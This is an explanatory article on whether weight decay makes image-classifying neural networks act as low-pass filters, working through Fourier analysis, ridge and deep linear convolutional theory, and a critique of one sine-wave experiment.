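# Weight decay as a low-pass filter in neural networks, and its effect on robustness to blur and noise

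## Spatial frequency, weight decay and image corruptions

Weight decay is a standard technique for training neural networks. At every training step, the optimiser adjusts the network's weights and also shrinks each one slightly towards zero. Practitioners use weight decay to keep weights from growing too large and to limit overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training examples that do not recur in new data. The usual explanation is that small weights make the network simpler, but this leaves open which features of the data are lost when the weights have to stay small.

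For networks that classify images, one proposed answer comes from signal processing. Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained a small image classifier with and without weight decay and concluded that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, meaning that the network keeps the broad shapes and smooth shading in a picture and discards the fine texture. On Lu's account the network then copes better with low-resolution images and worse with Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the whole picture. There are three claims here, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others:

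- The filter claim: weight decay makes a network rely more on low spatial frequencies.
- The blur claim: this reliance helps when an image has lost its fine detail.
- The noise claim: the same reliance hurts when noise covers all frequencies.

Weight decay could act as a low-pass filter without having the claimed effect on robustness to noise. A network trained with weight decay could also do badly under noise for reasons unrelated to frequency.

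### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image. A clear sky contains almost only low frequencies, while a distant picket fence contains a strong high frequency. Sharp edges also contain high frequencies, because the brightness jumps within a pixel or two.

The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a grid of pixel values as a sum of waves, one for each frequency that fits on the grid. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 4, 3, 4. It is the sum of three patterns:

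- a constant: 5, 5, 5, 5
- a slow wave of height 3: 3, 0, −3, 0
- a fine stripe of height 1: 1, −1, 1, −1

For a row of N pixels x(n), the formula is X(k) = Σ x(n)·e^(−2πikn/N), summed over the pixels, where k is the number of cycles the wave completes across the row. Here it gives X(0) = 20, X(1) = X(3) = 6 and X(2) = 4. Dividing by four recovers the constant of 5 and the stripe of 1. The slow wave appears at both k = 1 and k = 3, with half its height of 3 at each. The stripe is the fastest wave possible in this row, since pixel values can't alternate faster than once per pixel.

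The squared size of a component is its power. The squared pixel values add up to 122, and so do the powers of the Fourier components when each is divided by four. This equality, Parseval's theorem, holds for any image.

Photographs can be split into waves the same way in two dimensions, with the waves running horizontally, vertically and at every angle in between. Much of the research on this topic uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Each image has 1,024 Fourier components per colour channel, and the highest-frequency horizontal or vertical wave completes 16 cycles across it.

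### Convolution and low-pass filters

Most image classifiers in this literature consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and outputs a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. By the convolution theorem, the Fourier transform of the output equals the transform of the kernel times the transform of the image at each frequency.

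We can check this on the four-pixel row by applying the kernel ¼, ½, ¼, which mixes each pixel with its two neighbours, and wrapping the row round at its ends. The output is 6.5, 5, 3.5, 5, which is a constant of 5 plus a slow wave of height 1.5, with no stripe. The kernel has multiplied the constant by 1, the slow wave by ½ and the stripe by 0, without moving anything from one frequency to another.

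This kernel is a low-pass filter, meaning that it weakens high frequencies relative to low ones. Shrinking all frequencies by the same factor is not low-pass filtering, however strong the shrinkage. For example, halving every pixel in the original row gives 4.5, 2, 1.5, 2, in which the three patterns have heights 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. These heights are in the same 5:3:1 proportion as before, so the picture is dimmer but just as sharp.

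### The weight decay update

Write L(w) for the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Plain gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ makes the update

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η∇L(w).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step. If the gradient were zero, 10,000 steps would shrink a weight to about 37% of its starting value. *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay* explains that adding an L2 penalty to the loss gives the same update, which means minimising L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

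In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter proved the equivalence for plain stochastic gradient descent and showed that it fails for adaptive optimisers such as Adam. These optimisers rescale each weight's gradient according to the size of its past gradients, which also rescales the penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, shrinks the weights directly instead. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the equivalence also fails for gradient descent with momentum, which Lu used.

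Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, (1 − ηλ), so a decay step alone scales a kernel's Fourier transform equally at every frequency. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) rewrites the L2-penalised training problem in frequency space. By Parseval's theorem, the penalty there is still a plain sum of squares, which penalises all frequencies equally. So if weight decay does produce a low-pass network, the gradient must rebuild the weights faster at low frequencies than at high ones. Whether it does so depends on the training images.

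Weight decay may also affect frequency content less directly. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) cites several recent analyses according to which weight decay in contemporary networks mostly speeds up and stabilises training, and does little as an explicit penalty. If that is right, a difference in frequency content between two trained networks may come from differences in how their training progressed.

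### Blur, low resolution and white noise

In this literature, a corruption is a degradation of a test image that nobody designed to fool the network. Blur, low resolution and noise are corruptions, and each is simple to describe in terms of frequency.

Blur is convolution with a smoothing kernel, so it is a low-pass filter. Researchers usually model it with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel, and a wider kernel removes a wider range of frequencies.

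Lowering the resolution means keeping only every T-th pixel. *Stochastic Frequency Masking to Improve Super-Resolution and Denoising Networks* (El Helou, Zhou and Süsstrunk, 2020) describes the resulting spectrum as the sum of T stretched and shifted copies of the original. Where the copies overlap, high frequencies appear as low ones, which is called aliasing. For example, the row 9, 4, 3, 4 has an average of 5, but keeping every second pixel leaves 9, 3, with an average of 6. The extra 1 comes from the fine stripe, which now appears as overall brightness. Blurring first avoids this, because the blurred row 6.5, 5, 3.5, 5 shrinks to 6.5, 3.5, which has the correct average of 5. Software therefore normally applies a low-pass filter before it discards pixels. An image reduced from 32 to 16 pixels wide can then hold at most 8 cycles across its width, and any higher frequencies are lost.

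Blur and low resolution both remove high frequencies, but blur does so gradually, while downsampling without filtering first also contaminates the low frequencies. Results about one therefore apply only roughly to the other. Lu's claim about blur is based on tests that reduced resolution.

Gaussian noise adds a random value from a bell curve to every pixel. If the values are independent from pixel to pixel, the noise is also white, which means that its expected power is the same at every frequency. *A Review Paper* (2015), a survey of image noise models, warns that neither property implies the other. For example, noise can follow a bell curve at each pixel and still vary smoothly across the picture. The tests relevant here use white Gaussian noise.

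The effect of white noise on a picture depends on how much power the picture has at each frequency. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the spatial frequency. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports a measured exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for a natural scene cut into patches, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found a slope of about −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequency, after averaging 12,000 patches. El Helou and colleagues allow a falloff anywhere from 1/f to 1/f², depending on the scene, and Godfrey and colleagues give about 1/f. Some of this spread may arise because some writers report power and others report amplitude, which is the square root of power. For example, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), describe amplitude as falling as 1/f, which is equivalent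 to power falling as 1/f².

Suppose an image has power 1,600 at one cycle across its width, and the power falls as 1/f². Now add white noise with power 25 at every frequency. Doubling the size of the random values raises the noise power to 100.

| Cycles across the image | Image power | Signal-to-noise ratio, noise power 25 | Signal-to-noise ratio, noise power 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 64 | 16 |
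| 2 | 400 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

With the weaker noise, image and noise are equally strong at 8 cycles, and the noise is stronger at higher frequencies. With the stronger noise, they are equally strong at 4 cycles. The coarse structure of the image survives in both cases. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) derive the same ordering for image generators that learn to remove added noise, and confirm it on CIFAR-10. As the noise increases, it obscures fine detail well before large shapes.

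The imbalance is made worse by how few components have low frequencies. In a 32-pixel-square image, only 49 of the 1,024 components have a frequency of 4 cycles or less. Under a 1/f² law, they hold about half of the image's power (excluding the constant component) but receive under 5% of the noise.

A network that ignored everything above 8 cycles would lose some real detail but avoid most of the noise, so the simplest expectation is that a low-pass network does better under white noise, as it does under blur. Lu explains the opposite result by arguing that the noise also corrupts the low frequencies, and that the network depends too heavily on these because it has lost the redundant features that an unregularised network retains. But white noise does the least damage relative to the signal at low frequencies. Lu's explanation is possible, but the fact that the noise is broadband is not enough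 to support it.

Low-pass behaviour makes a network more vulnerable to some corruptions, such as fog and changes of contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of different corruptions and found that these two alter an image mostly at low frequencies, which a low-pass network relies on. High frequencies are also useful for classification, even though they have little power in natural images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on heavily filtered versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. Accuracy exceeded 30% when the images contained little but blobs of colour, and reached about 50% when they contained only high frequencies and people could barely see anything in them.

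### Three meanings of "frequency"

So far, "frequency" has meant spatial frequency in the image. Papers on weight decay also use the word in two other senses, often without flagging the difference.

The kernel spectrum is the power of a convolution kernel's weights at each spatial frequency. By the convolution theorem, it describes exactly how a single convolution scales the power of its input at each frequency. It does not describe a whole network, because most networks apply a nonlinear step between convolutions, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, and this moves power between frequencies. For example, setting negative values to zero turns the stripe pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which raises its average from 0 to ½. A later layer with a perfectly smooth kernel can respond to that average, and therefore to fine texture in the image.

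The other is function frequency, which is how fast the network's output varies as its input moves through the space of possible images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, distinguish this "response frequency" from image frequency, and two toy classifiers show how much the two can differ. The first outputs the sine of a thousand times the image's average brightness. It depends only on the lowest spatial frequency, but its output changes greatly with tiny changes in brightness. The second outputs the difference between two neighbouring pixels. This function is linear, and therefore very smooth, but it responds most strongly to the finest detail.

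Confusing the two senses of frequency leads to errors. Rahaman and colleagues report in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) that low-frequency noise in the training labels harms a network trained on handwritten digits, while high-frequency label noise hardly matters. Frequency here describes how quickly the noise varies as a function over the space of images. The network learned the slowly varying errors easily and the rapidly varying ones late, but this doesn't show how it would respond to noise on pixels.

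The spatial frequency of images and the frequency of the function a network learns are related, and researchers can measure how. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added wave-shaped errors to the labels of CIFAR-10, with each wave running along a chosen spatial frequency. The networks learned the errors more readily when that spatial frequency was low. The researchers suggested several possible causes, including the statistics of photographs and the convolutional design, but did not decide between them. They also found that a single number cannot adequately summarize function frequency, because more accurate CIFAR-10 networks varied more slowly between images of the same class and faster between images of different classes. Weight decay could therefore lower the frequency of a network's kernels but not of its output, or lower the output's frequency within classes but not between them. Establishing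 any of these effects would still not show how the network handles a blurred or noisy photograph.

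## What linear models predict about weight decay and frequency

Whether weight decay produces a low-pass filter depends on the training images. This is easiest to see in linear models, because their weights under an L2 penalty have an exact formula. Godfrey and colleagues derived this formula in frequency space to explain why convolutional networks respond more to some spatial frequencies than to others. They did not apply it to blurred or noisy images, but extending it to them takes only a few lines of algebra. The result supports the filter claim and a weak version of the blur claim, but contradicts the noise claim.

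### Ridge regression, one frequency at a time

Consider a model that outputs one number, a weighted sum of the pixels. An image's Fourier components carry the same information as its pixels, so the output is also a weighted sum of the components, with one coefficient v per frequency. Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. (Halving both terms gives the L2-penalised loss from the previous section, with the same minimum.)

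Take one component x, with mean zero and variance τ across the training images, and write c for the average of x times the target y. If different components are uncorrelated, the part of the objective that involves v is

τv² − 2cv + λv².

This is smallest at v = c/(τ + λ). Without the penalty it is smallest at c/τ, the least-squares coefficient v_LS. So

v = τ/(τ + λ) · v_LS.

Shrinking a coefficient reduces the penalty by the same amount at every frequency, but it reduces accuracy in proportion to τ, which measures how much that frequency varies between training images. Weight decay therefore shrinks the coefficients most at frequencies that vary little. The derivation assumes that the components are uncorrelated, which Godfrey and colleagues found to be a reasonable approximation on CIFAR-10.

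Now suppose that the variance over a set of photographs follows the 1/f² law from the previous section, with a value of 1,600 at one cycle across the image. The ridge factor τ/(τ + λ) is then:

| Cycles across the image | Variance τ | Factor, λ = 25 | Factor, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

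This is a low-pass filter with a gradual slope. The factor falls to one half at the frequency where τ equals λ. If τ follows a 1/f² law, quadrupling λ halves that frequency.

The filter's shape depends entirely on the data. If someone removed the low frequencies from every training image, τ would be zero at those frequencies, and the same penalty would produce a high-pass filter. If every frequency had the same variance, the penalty would shrink all the coefficients equally and filter nothing. Godfrey and colleagues point out that standard preprocessing, which subtracts the mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation, leaves the imbalance between frequencies in place. Removing it would require rescaling each Fourier component separately, which is far less common.

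The formula also only compares a penalised model with an unpenalised one. If the labels depend mainly on fine texture, v_LS may be so large at high frequencies that the penalised model still relies most on those frequencies, though less than it would without the penalty.

Suppose images have only two frequency bands, a low one with variance 1 and a high one with variance 0.01, and both least-squares coefficients are 1. With a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1, the low-band coefficient shrinks by 9%, to 1/1.1 = 0.909, and the high-band coefficient shrinks by 91%, to 0.01/0.11 = 0.091.

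Early stopping can give a model without a penalty almost the same coefficients as weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues give the standard result that, for gradient descent on a linear model starting from zero, each coefficient reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−τt) of its least-squares value after training time t (roughly, the number of steps times the learning rate). At t = 10 the two coefficients in the example are 1.000 and 0.095, which is close to the ridge solution. Bishop (1995), in *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, likewise found close similarities between regularisation and early stopping. So a network trained without weight decay is not necessarily an unfiltered baseline, and the effect of weight decay may depend on training time.

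### How depth turns shrinkage into a cutoff

A convolutional network with no nonlinear steps is still a linear model, but weight decay acts on it differently. By the convolution theorem, each layer multiplies each frequency in its input by a separate coefficient. With one channel and L layers (L here is the depth, not the loss), the whole network multiplies a frequency by v = w₁·w₂·…·w_L, where wᵢ is layer i's coefficient at that frequency. Weight decay penalises the individual wᵢ rather than their product v.

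There are many ways to build a given v out of L factors. The cheapest is to make them all the same size, |v|^(1/L), because numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. The penalty for that frequency is then λL|v|^(2/L). Adding up the frequencies gives the one-channel case of Godfrey and colleagues' theorem: minimising the loss of an L-layer linear convolutional network with an L2 penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss of a single linear model with the penalty

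λL Σ|v|^(2/L).

When there are several colour channels and classes, each frequency has a small matrix instead of the single number v, and the penalty applies to that matrix's singular values. The theorem holds for any loss function.

Depth changes how heavily weight decay penalizes small coefficients relative to large ones. In a one-layer model, a coefficient of 0.01 adds a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty as a coefficient of 1. With two layers it adds a hundredth as much, with four layers a tenth, and with ten layers about 40%. In very deep models, the penalty depends almost entirely on how many frequencies the network uses, so weakening a frequency without removing it barely reduces the penalty.

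With two layers, the penalty is 2λ|v|, which makes the problem an instance of the LASSO, a standard method in statistics. When v_LS is positive, raising the coefficient slightly from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of 2τ·v_LS and increases the penalty at a rate of 2λ. The cutoff is therefore at τ·v_LS = λ. Below it, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero. Above it, the coefficient is v_LS − λ/τ. Ridge regression never sets a useful coefficient to exactly zero, because the slope of its penalty λv² is zero at v = 0, so a small enough increase always reduces the error by more than it raises the penalty.

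In the two-band example, the low-band coefficient becomes 1 − 0.1/1 = 0.9. For the high band, λ/τ is 10, which exceeds 1, so the coefficient is 0. The extra layer therefore removes the high band completely instead of reducing it by 91%.

With more than two layers, the penalty rises infinitely steeply at zero, so zero is always a local minimum for every coefficient. Gradient descent may get stuck there even when a better solution exists, so it won't necessarily find the best possible weights, which the theorem describes.

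This penalty can also arise without weight decay. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same exponent, 2/L, in networks trained without it. They studied two-class problems that a linear model can solve perfectly, and assumed that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. Under those conditions, gradient descent leads to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing Σ|v|^(2/L) while classifying every training example with a fixed margin. In fully connected linear networks with one output, depth made no difference. The extra selectivity of deep networks therefore comes from convolution, and weight decay may only be strengthening an effect that would occur without it.

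Wen and Jacot (2024), in *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?*, extended the depth argument to networks with ReLU, the nonlinear step that sets negative values to zero. They argued that for a deep network to represent a given function, the squared size of its weights must grow as the depth times a count of the frequencies that the middle layers keep. They proved that the required squared size is at most this much, proved a matching lower bound in some cases, and conjectured that it holds in general.

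The count is also weighted if the network uses pooling, the local averaging that many networks apply between layers. Weight decay penalizes every frequency equally without pooling, but with pooling it scales the penalty on a frequency by 1/m², where m is the factor by which the averaging multiplies that frequency. For example, the kernel ¼, ½, ¼ halves the slow wave in a four-pixel row, so the penalty for keeping that wave is four times the penalty for keeping the constant. The same kernel removes the fine stripe entirely. Pooling therefore adds a second preference for low frequencies, which would exist even if the training images had a flat spectrum.

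### Removing a band and adding noise

To see what these coefficients imply for blur and noise, let the target in the two-band example be the sum of the two components. The unpenalised model then fits clean images perfectly. Removing the high band is a crude version of blur. For white noise, add an independent random value of variance 0.1 to each band. The expected squared errors are:

| Test images | No penalty | Ridge | Two layers (LASSO) |
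|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.0165 | 0.0200 |
| High band removed | 0.0100 | 0.0183 | 0.0200 |
| Noise of variance 0.1 per band | 0.2000 | 0.1000 | 0.1010 |

Removing the high band adds 0.0100 to the error of the unpenalised model but only 0.0018 to that of the ridge model. The two-layer model's error does not change, because it wasn't using the band. The penalised models therefore degrade less, as the blur claim requires. But the ridge model still has a larger error than the unpenalised model afterwards, because the penalty also shrank its low-band coefficient. The two-band example therefore does not explain Lu's stronger claim that the regularised network was more accurate outright on low-resolution images.

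The model multiplies the noise in each band by that band's coefficient, so white noise of variance σ² adds σ²Σv² to the squared error. Without a penalty, the added error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. With ridge, it is 0.1 × (0.826 + 0.008) = 0.083, which brings the total to 0.1 when added to the clean error of 0.0165. Ridge makes every nonzero coefficient smaller, so it reduces the damage from white noise at any noise level and for any λ, although Lu saw the opposite in a real network.

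The ridge model doesn't always have the lower total error. At a noise variance of 0.01, its error is 0.025 and the unpenalised model's is 0.020, because its lower sensitivity to noise doesn't yet offset its worse fit on clean images. The two errors are equal at a variance of about 0.014. Even below that variance, the ridge model's error grows more slowly as the noise increases. Lu's test found that performance declined faster under noise with weight decay, which conflicts with the linear prediction regardless of which model has the lower error at first.

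### Training with noise and the Wiener filter

The ridge model's error under noise is exactly 0.1000 because λ happens to equal the noise variance. If we train a linear model on noisy images, its squared error averaged over the noise is the clean error plus σ²Σv², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ². Ridge with λ = 0.1 therefore has the lowest error at this noise level of any linear model of these two bands.

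Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved a more general version that covers nonlinear networks. Tikhonov regularisation is the family of smoothness penalties that includes ridge. If the noise is small, training on noisy inputs has the same solution as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Expanding the noisy error also produces a term in the second derivatives, which would make a poor penalty because it could be negative. Bishop showed that this term vanishes to leading order at the minimum, because the network's output there already matches the average target.

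Bishop's penalty and weight decay coincide in a linear model, where the derivatives are the coefficients, but they differ in a deep network, where weights of the same total size can produce a steep output or a flat one. Wen and Jacot's analysis partly links the two. In it, the largest part of the L2 penalty depends on the number of frequencies, and the next-largest grows with the logarithm of the network's derivatives, so the penalty somewhat discourages steep changes in a deep ReLU network's output. That should help against small noise, although penalizing the logarithm of the derivatives restrains them much less than penalizing their square, as Bishop's penalty does.

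Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, studied networks trained with noise added to every layer except the last. For regression, the noise again acts mainly as a penalty on squared derivatives, here those of the output with respect to each layer's activations. They showed that this penalty discourages functions with high-frequency components, most strongly in the layers near the output. These are frequencies of the function, not the image, so the penalty would be large for the sine classifier from the previous section, even though that classifier uses only an image's average brightness.

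For spatial frequency, the more useful comparison is with the Wiener filter, a classical method for recovering a signal from noise. Suppose a component of an image has power S, the noise has power N, and we multiply the noisy component by a gain h to get as close as possible to the original. The expected squared error is

(1 − h)²S + h²N.

The first term is the signal the filter removes, and the second is the noise it passes. Their sum is smallest at h = S/(S + N), which is the ridge factor with N in place of λ. The two right-hand columns in the table of ridge factors are therefore also the best gains for denoising photographs with noise power 25 and 100. In this setting, a ridge model is equivalent to a least-squares model with a Wiener filter in front of it, and that filter is low-pass for photographs with white noise.

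A filter designed for strong noise will discard too much signal when the noise is weak. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. Smoothing noisy images with a Gaussian kernel improved accuracy when the signal-to-noise ratio was low but could reduce it when the ratio was high. Those experiments filtered the images and did not change the training penalty, but they suggest that the Wiener trade-off extends beyond linear models.

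### Does the advantage survive rescaling?

One could object that squared error is the wrong measure for a classifier. A classifier picks the class with the highest output, so multiplying all its outputs by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions. Perhaps noise adds less to the ridge model's squared error only because all its outputs are smaller.

We can test this by multiplying the ridge coefficients, 0.909 and 0.091, by 1.1 to get 1 and 0.1, so that the low band has the same coefficient in both models. Noise of variance 0.1 per band then adds 0.101 to the output variance of the rescaled model and 0.2 to that of the unpenalised model. The images contribute 1.0001 and 1.01 respectively, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 9.9 with the penalty and 5.05 without. Shrinking both coefficients equally would have left the ratio at 5.05, so the whole improvement comes from the low-pass filtering.

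This result holds more generally. For white noise, the output's signal-to-noise ratio is Στv² divided by σ²Σv², which is the average of τ weighted by v², divided by σ². Ridge shifts the weights towards frequencies with larger τ, which raises this average. This happens for any labels as long as the components are uncorrelated, unless every frequency in use has the same variance.

A better signal-to-noise ratio does not by itself guarantee better decisions, since the penalty also distorts the clean output. So suppose that the components follow bell curves and the task is to say whether their sum is positive. The proportion of wrong answers then follows from the correlation between the model's output and the true sum:

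| Test images | No penalty | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 2.9% |
| High band removed | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Noise of variance 0.1 per band | 13.3% | 10.2% |

The ridge classifier still performs better under noise. Once blur removes the high band, the two classifiers make identical decisions, because each outputs a positive multiple of the low component. The ridge model degrades less under blur only because it already made most of the same mistakes on clean images. With more than two bands, the surviving coefficients could be in better or worse proportion than before, so the ridge model could be more accurate under blur, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

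Lu attributes the damage from noise to over-reliance on low frequencies and the loss of redundant features. Neither part of this explanation works in the linear model. If all the noise falls in the low band, with variance 0.1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10.1 without the penalty and 10.0 with it. The penalised model loses its advantage when the noise is concentrated where it is most exposed, but it is only slightly worse than the unpenalised model.

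To model redundancy, suppose the high band is an exact copy of the low band at a tenth of the strength, and the target is the low band. This breaks the assumption of uncorrelated components, and many pairs of coefficients now fit perfectly. Relying on the low band alone (coefficients 1 and 0) adds 0.100 to the error under noise of variance 0.1. Relying on both bands equally (0.5 and 5) adds 2.5, because the model has to amplify the faint copy and its noise. The best pair is about 0.990 and 0.099, which adds 0.099. A weak L2 penalty selects this pair because it also has the smallest sum of squares. Weight decay therefore keeps a small weight on the high band, even though this reduces the added error by only about 0.001 compared with using the low band alone.

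If an adversary can change each Fourier component of the input by up to ε, the largest possible change in a linear model's output is εΣ|v|, where v are the model's Fourier coefficients. A two-layer linear convolutional network tends towards the smallest Σ|v| even without weight decay, and *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) concludes that such networks are already maximally robust to these perturbations. Small coefficients therefore make linear models more robust to both random and worst-case noise.

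### What the linear theory leaves out

Lu's network was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. The linear theory doesn't cover its nonlinear steps, small kernels, batch normalisation or residual connections, and any of these could break the link between weight decay and noise.

Nonlinear steps move power between frequencies, so the network no longer has one fixed coefficient per frequency. They can also turn broadband noise into a low-frequency error. If a ReLU receives Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is about 0.4σ. A flat patch of a noisy image can therefore come out of the layer brighter, and later low-pass layers will pass the change on. This mechanism, which linear theory leaves out, could explain the noise claim, but this argument doesn't show how large the effect is in trained networks.

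The depth theorem assumes that each kernel is as large as the image. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, use the fact that the Fourier coefficients of such a kernel can take any values, apart from the symmetry that real numbers impose. The coefficients of a small kernel can't be chosen independently. For example, a symmetric kernel with weights a, b, a multiplies a wave with k cycles across N pixels by b + 2a·cos(2πk/N). Two numbers fix its response at every frequency, so it can't remove one frequency without changing others. Stacking layers allows sharper filters, but the problem no longer separates into one problem per frequency. Gunasekar and colleagues also warn that smaller kernels can change the bias they found.

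Batch normalisation rescales each channel's activations to a standard mean and variance, which cancels the scale of the weights before it. Halving every weight in a layer followed by batch normalisation cuts that layer's penalty to a quarter and leaves the network's output unchanged. In the linear model, λ produces a filter because shrinking the coefficients reduces accuracy. The network can shrink the weights in these layers without losing accuracy, so the trade-off behind the ridge factor disappears for them. Weight decay may still affect which frequencies they learn, but only by changing the course of training.

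Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, such a layer multiplies each frequency by 1 + w, where an ordinary layer would multiply it by w. Weight decay pulls w towards zero, at which point an ordinary layer blocks the frequency but a residual layer lets it through unchanged. The argument that depth sharpens the cutoff therefore doesn't apply to residual layers. This may be one reason why the predicted effect of weight decay appeared in Godfrey and colleagues' plain convolutional networks but not in their residual ones.

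## Fitting sine waves: the frequency of the learned function

The idea that weight decay filters frequencies grew out of research on function frequency, which is how fast a network's output varies as its input changes. Researchers trained networks to fit known curves and found that slow variations appeared in the output early in training and fast ones later. They call this ordering spectral bias, or the frequency principle. Lu built on that work by testing weight decay on sine waves, then on photographs.

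### Spectral bias

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network, 256 units wide, to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles over the input range. Over 80,000 training steps, the network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

Xu and colleagues looked for the same ordering in image classifiers. A Fourier transform over thousands of pixel dimensions is impractical, so they split the labels into a smooth part and a high-frequency part. The smooth part at each image is a weighted average of the labels of nearby images, and the high-frequency part is the remainder. The network's error fell much faster on the smooth part than on the high-frequency part, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, and in networks as large as the 16-layer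 VGG16. According to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), the ordering also appears with training algorithms other than plain gradient descent, such as L-BFGS.

One explanation is that a network learns separate components of a function, each at its own rate. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved this for networks with far more weights than they need in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. Each component's rate depends on an eigenvalue κ of the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the network learns the slowly varying components more easily. In the simplest version, a component reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−κt) of its target after training time t. This is the formula for the linear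 model in the previous section, with κ in place of the variance τ.

Another explanation concerns the size of the weights, which weight decay keeps small. A wave sin kx has a maximum slope of k, so sin 50x is ten times as steep as sin 5x. A ReLU network's slope cannot exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. Rahaman and colleagues argue that networks learn high-frequency waves later because these norms grow only gradually, and they observed the norms rising as their network fitted higher frequencies.

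The same bound gives a minimum L2 penalty for each wave. A layer's squared weights add up to at least its squared spectral norm, so for three layers to reach a slope of k, their squared weights must add up to at least 3k^(2/3). That is about 9 for sin 5x and 41 for sin 50x. Unlike the L2 penalty on a kernel's spatial frequencies, this minimum favours low frequencies whatever the training data. It depends on steepness, though, so it is the same for 0.1 sin 50x as for sin 5x.

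Rahaman and colleagues tested the effect of weight size by capping a network's weights and training it to fit a sharp spike, which contains all frequencies equally. With a tight cap, the network did not learn the higher frequencies within 60,000 training steps. They did not use weight decay, which shrinks weights gradually instead of imposing a hard cap, but the result makes it plausible that weight decay would also limit high frequencies in the learned function.

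### Lu's sine-wave experiment

Lu trained a three-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units to fit

f(x) = sin 5x + sin 20x + sin 50x

for x between 0 and 2π, using three strengths of weight decay. The results are given as explained variance, a score for how well the network captured each wave:

| Wave | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin 5x | 0.799 | 0.775 | 0.560 |
| sin 20x | 0.338 | 0.193 | 0.086 |
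| sin 50x | 0.072 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

At λ = 0.001, the score for the slowest wave fell by 3%, while the other two fell by 43% and 34%. Lu concludes that weight decay is a "frequency-selective filter" that keeps the signal and removes noise, and says the result "directly proves" that weight decay does not shrink weights uniformly.

The proof does not work because shrinking every weight by the same factor can affect the output very unevenly, as in the two-band ridge model. The word "noise" is also misleading, because all three waves are part of the target. They have the same height, so a network that drops sin 50x has failed to learn a third of the target's variance. Lu did not add noise to this task or report accuracy on held-out points, so the experiment cannot show that dropping the fast wave helps a network generalise.

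The table partly fits the description of a low-pass filter. Weight decay reduced the scores for both faster waves relative to the score for sin 5x. But it reduced the score for sin 20x more than the score for sin 50x, which is the reverse of low-pass filtering. The reductions were 43% and 34% with λ = 0.001, and 75% and 61% with λ = 0.01.

This reversal may not mean much, because the network had barely learned sin 50x in the first place. Its score for that wave fell by only 0.025 at λ = 0.001, and Lu does not report repeated runs that would show whether this exceeds chance. The drop of 0.145 in the middle wave's score is more convincing. At λ = 0.01 the slowest wave also lost 30% of its score, and Lu acknowledges that the network was underfitting at that setting.

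### Filtering or slower learning?

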